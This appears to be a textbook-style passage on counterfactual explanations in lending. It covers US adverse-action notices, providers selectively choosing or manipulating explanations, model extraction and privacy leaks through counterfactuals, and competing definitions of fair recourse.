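US lenders have to give refused applicants an "adverse-action notice" with specific reasons. In its official interpretation, the CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, says lenders must disclose the *principal* reasons and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

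The reasons can be very brief, though. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the official commentary, which says that a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. A lender can therefore comply by writing "income" without saying how much would be enough.

A counterfactual can even omit a principal reason. The commentary accepts, as one method of finding the principal reasons, comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people average an income of 38, a debt of 7 and 2 years in the job.

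| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Debt | −2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Years in job | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The notice would list income and debt, but the counterfactual "income 44" mentions only income. A US lender that wants to give counterfactuals should therefore provide them in addition to the usual reasons.

In 2022, the CFPB issued a circular stating that lenders must still give specific reasons when they use complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It withdrew 67 documents that day, including another circular on adverse-action notices, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025). The duty to give specific reasons comes from the underlying law and regulation, not from either circular. A National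 Consumer Law Center article (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

### The provider chooses what to show

Most refusals have many valid counterfactuals, and different explainers find different ones. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst Counterfactual Explanations*, compared 12 methods on 40 datasets with two types of model, producing about 192,000 explanations. They found high levels of disagreement. Someone with access to several explanations could often pick one that included or omitted a particular feature.

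A dishonest provider could exploit this. Suppose a bank's model would approve an applicant if they either earned 44 or lived in a different postcode. If the bank discloses only the income change, the applicant won't learn that the postcode mattered. Checking validity wouldn't expose the omission, because the disclosed counterfactual is true.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a provider whose interests conflict with the applicant's can choose the explainer, its distance function and its settings, and that there is no single correct explanation to compare the result with. Huang and Grote report that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call such self-serving selection "explanation hacking" and propose giving the explanation that best helps the person understand why the decision was made.

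Huang and Grote think this is not enough for contesting a decision. Suppose Kenji was turned down for a job he would have got if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. They argue that he should be able to use the second counterfactual to demand a review, even if experience was the main reason for the decision.

The usual rules for actionable advice forbid changes to race, so they would exclude that counterfactual. A single counterfactual therefore can't be expected to both advise an applicant and reveal discrimination.

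Checking for discrimination also takes more than one test per feature. A model might reject a non-white woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. With five yes/no features, there are 31 combinations of changes to check. Even if none of them changes the decision, the model may still discriminate through a related feature such as postcode.

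There are several ways to limit the provider's freedom:

- **Show several diverse counterfactuals.** This gives applicants more options, but the provider still chooses the set. Diversity terms reward differences between counterfactuals and don't ensure that the set includes the one that would embarrass the bank.
- **Fix the method in advance.** A regulator could require the bank to register its explainer, distance function and settings before it makes any decisions. The bank could then no longer choose a convenient answer for each applicant, but it could still register a method that suits it overall.
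- **Let applicants ask.** Huang and Grote suggest allowing people to test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. Kenji could then ask about race directly. This works only if people know what to ask and the bank answers truthfully.
- **Bring in an outside auditor.** An auditor with access to the model can search for counterfactuals without relying on the bank's choices. Bordt and colleagues object that someone with this much access can examine the model directly and has little need of the bank's explanations. That's true of the auditor, but applicants still need explanations, and the auditor can check that theirs are representative.

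The most useful step for a bank acting in good faith is to run two separate searches, one to find changes applicants can make and the other to find decisions that depend on features the bank shouldn't use.

### Models that look fair to an auditor

A provider can also manipulate the model itself. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, 2021) trained neural networks on loan and violent-crime data so that ordinary counterfactual searches suggested changes of similar size for two groups. When they altered the inputs slightly, the same searches suggested changes up to 20 times smaller for one group. An auditor comparing the groups on the original inputs would have considered the model fair, while a provider who knew about the alteration could have offered the favoured group easier changes.

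The result held for several explainers, including DiCE and Wachter's method. Slack and colleagues built these models to show that the manipulation was possible; they did not find a lender using it. The instability is deliberate on the provider's part, unlike the accidental fragility that makes advice fail after retraining.

The manipulation relies on searches that miss the closest counterfactual. A slight change to a case can't greatly change the distance to its *closest* counterfactual. Suppose a case 0.05 away from the applicant has a counterfactual at a distance of 0.10. That counterfactual is at most 0.15 away from the applicant, so a search that reported a distance of 2 for the applicant missed a much closer one.

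This manipulation would therefore not work against an exact solver, but large neural networks are usually too complex to solve exactly. For such networks, an auditor can run several explainers from different starting points, repeat the searches on slightly altered cases, and measure how far each counterfactual is from the original case. If the distances fall sharply for only one group, the auditor should investigate. Fixing the explainer in advance makes the manipulation easier because the provider knows which search to prepare for. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely only on the registered method.

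### What counterfactuals give away

Counterfactuals can reveal the model, although Wachter and colleagues recommended them partly because they explain a decision without doing so. The refused loan applicant could get approved by earning 14 more, owing 7 less or staying 4.67 years longer in the job. Each change has the same effect on the score, so the weights must be in proportion to 1/14, −1/7 and 1/4.67, or 1, −2 and 3. These are the bank's weights multiplied by ten. Anyone who knows that the score is a weighted sum of these three features can work out the whole decision rule from one applicant's letter.

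*Model Extraction from Counterfactual Explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) showed that someone can use a model's counterfactuals to train an accurate copy of it, even with few queries. Counterfactuals help because an ordinary query shows only which side of the decision boundary a case is on, while a close counterfactual also shows roughly where the boundary is. More complex models take more queries to copy. A competitor could use a copy to avoid the cost of developing a model, and an applicant could use it to look for ways to game the bank's model. But an outside researcher could use it to look for discrimination without the bank's cooperation.

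Counterfactuals can also reveal whose data the bank used. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2023) studies membership inference, which means working out whether a particular person was in the training data. Models are often more confident about cases they trained on, which can put those cases farther from the decision boundary. An unusually distant counterfactual can therefore suggest that the person was in the data. Pawelczyk and colleagues found significant leaks on real and artificial datasets. Knowing that someone was in the data may reveal little about a bank's customer, but it would be sensitive in itself if the model had been trained on patients at an addiction clinic.

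Endogenous explainers carry a more direct risk because they can return a real person's record. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2023) show in *The Privacy Issue of Counterfactual Explanations* how someone who recognises a few values in such a record could learn the rest. They propose replacing exact values with ranges that fit at least k people.

Every defence has a cost:

| Defence | What it protects | Cost |
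|---|---|---|
| Limit the number of queries | The model | People can test fewer counterfactuals of their own, and several people can still pool their answers |
| Aim well past the decision boundary | The model's exact threshold | Applicants have to do more than necessary |
| Give ranges that fit at least k people | Individual records | Some values in the range may not lead to approval |
| Train the model with added noise (differential privacy) | Membership of the training data | The model usually becomes less accurate |

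If the bank replaced "income 44" with "income 42 to 48", a third of that range would still lead to a refusal. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the trained model. That protection extends to counterfactuals that an explainer computes from the model alone, but not to those from NICE or FACE, which use the original records.

How much protection a bank needs depends on what it is protecting. A bank can reasonably ask applicants to accept a range if an exact figure would expose another customer's finances. It has a much weaker case for setting applicants a harder target in order to protect its own threshold.

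### Fairness of recourse

A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still make it much harder for one of them to reverse a refusal. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each group. In each, its model approves 60 people, of whom 54 repay, and refuses 40, of whom 30 would have defaulted. The model is right 84% of the time for both groups and makes the same kinds of mistake. But if the refused people in the first group score 2.8 and those in the second score 1.6, the first group must raise their income by 2 to be approved and the second by 14.

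Researchers have proposed several ways to define fair recourse. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, compare refused people's average distance from the decision boundary. Another definition, from work by Kavouras and colleagues on fairness between subgroups, compares the share of each group who can get approved within a given budget. The two can conflict, as in this example with four refused people from each group:

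| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra income each person needs | 2, 2, 2, 14 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |
| Share approved with up to 4 more | 75% | 0% |
| Share approved with up to 6 more | 75% | 100% |

The averages are equal, but group A is better off with a budget of 4 and group B with a budget of 6. An auditor should therefore look at the whole distribution of costs and separately count the people who can't get approved at all.

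Distance also leaves out how hard the change is to make. Suppose employers pay women 10% less than men for the same work. A man and a woman with identical records both need an income of 44, but she needs a job that would pay a man 48.9. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares the cost of the actions people would have to take, including the actions' side effects. It defines fairness for both groups and individuals. An individual is treated fairly if reversing the decision would have cost them the same had they belonged to the other group, with everything that follows from membership changed too. The paper shows that fair predictions don't guarantee fair recourse.

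In a lending experiment by Ustun and colleagues, leaving people under 35 out of the training data more than quadrupled the median cost of recourse for young adults. A bank that checked only its overall approval rate would have missed this, because the rate was the same whether or not the model was trained on people under 35.

Gupta and colleagues reduce such gaps by adding a penalty for unequal distances when they train the model. A bank that does this should check whether the averages became equal because recourse got harder for the better-off group. Von Kügelgen and colleagues question whether changing the model is always right. If women need a better job than men to reach the same income, the bank can make recourse easier for women who apply for loans, but only employers can remove the difference in pay.
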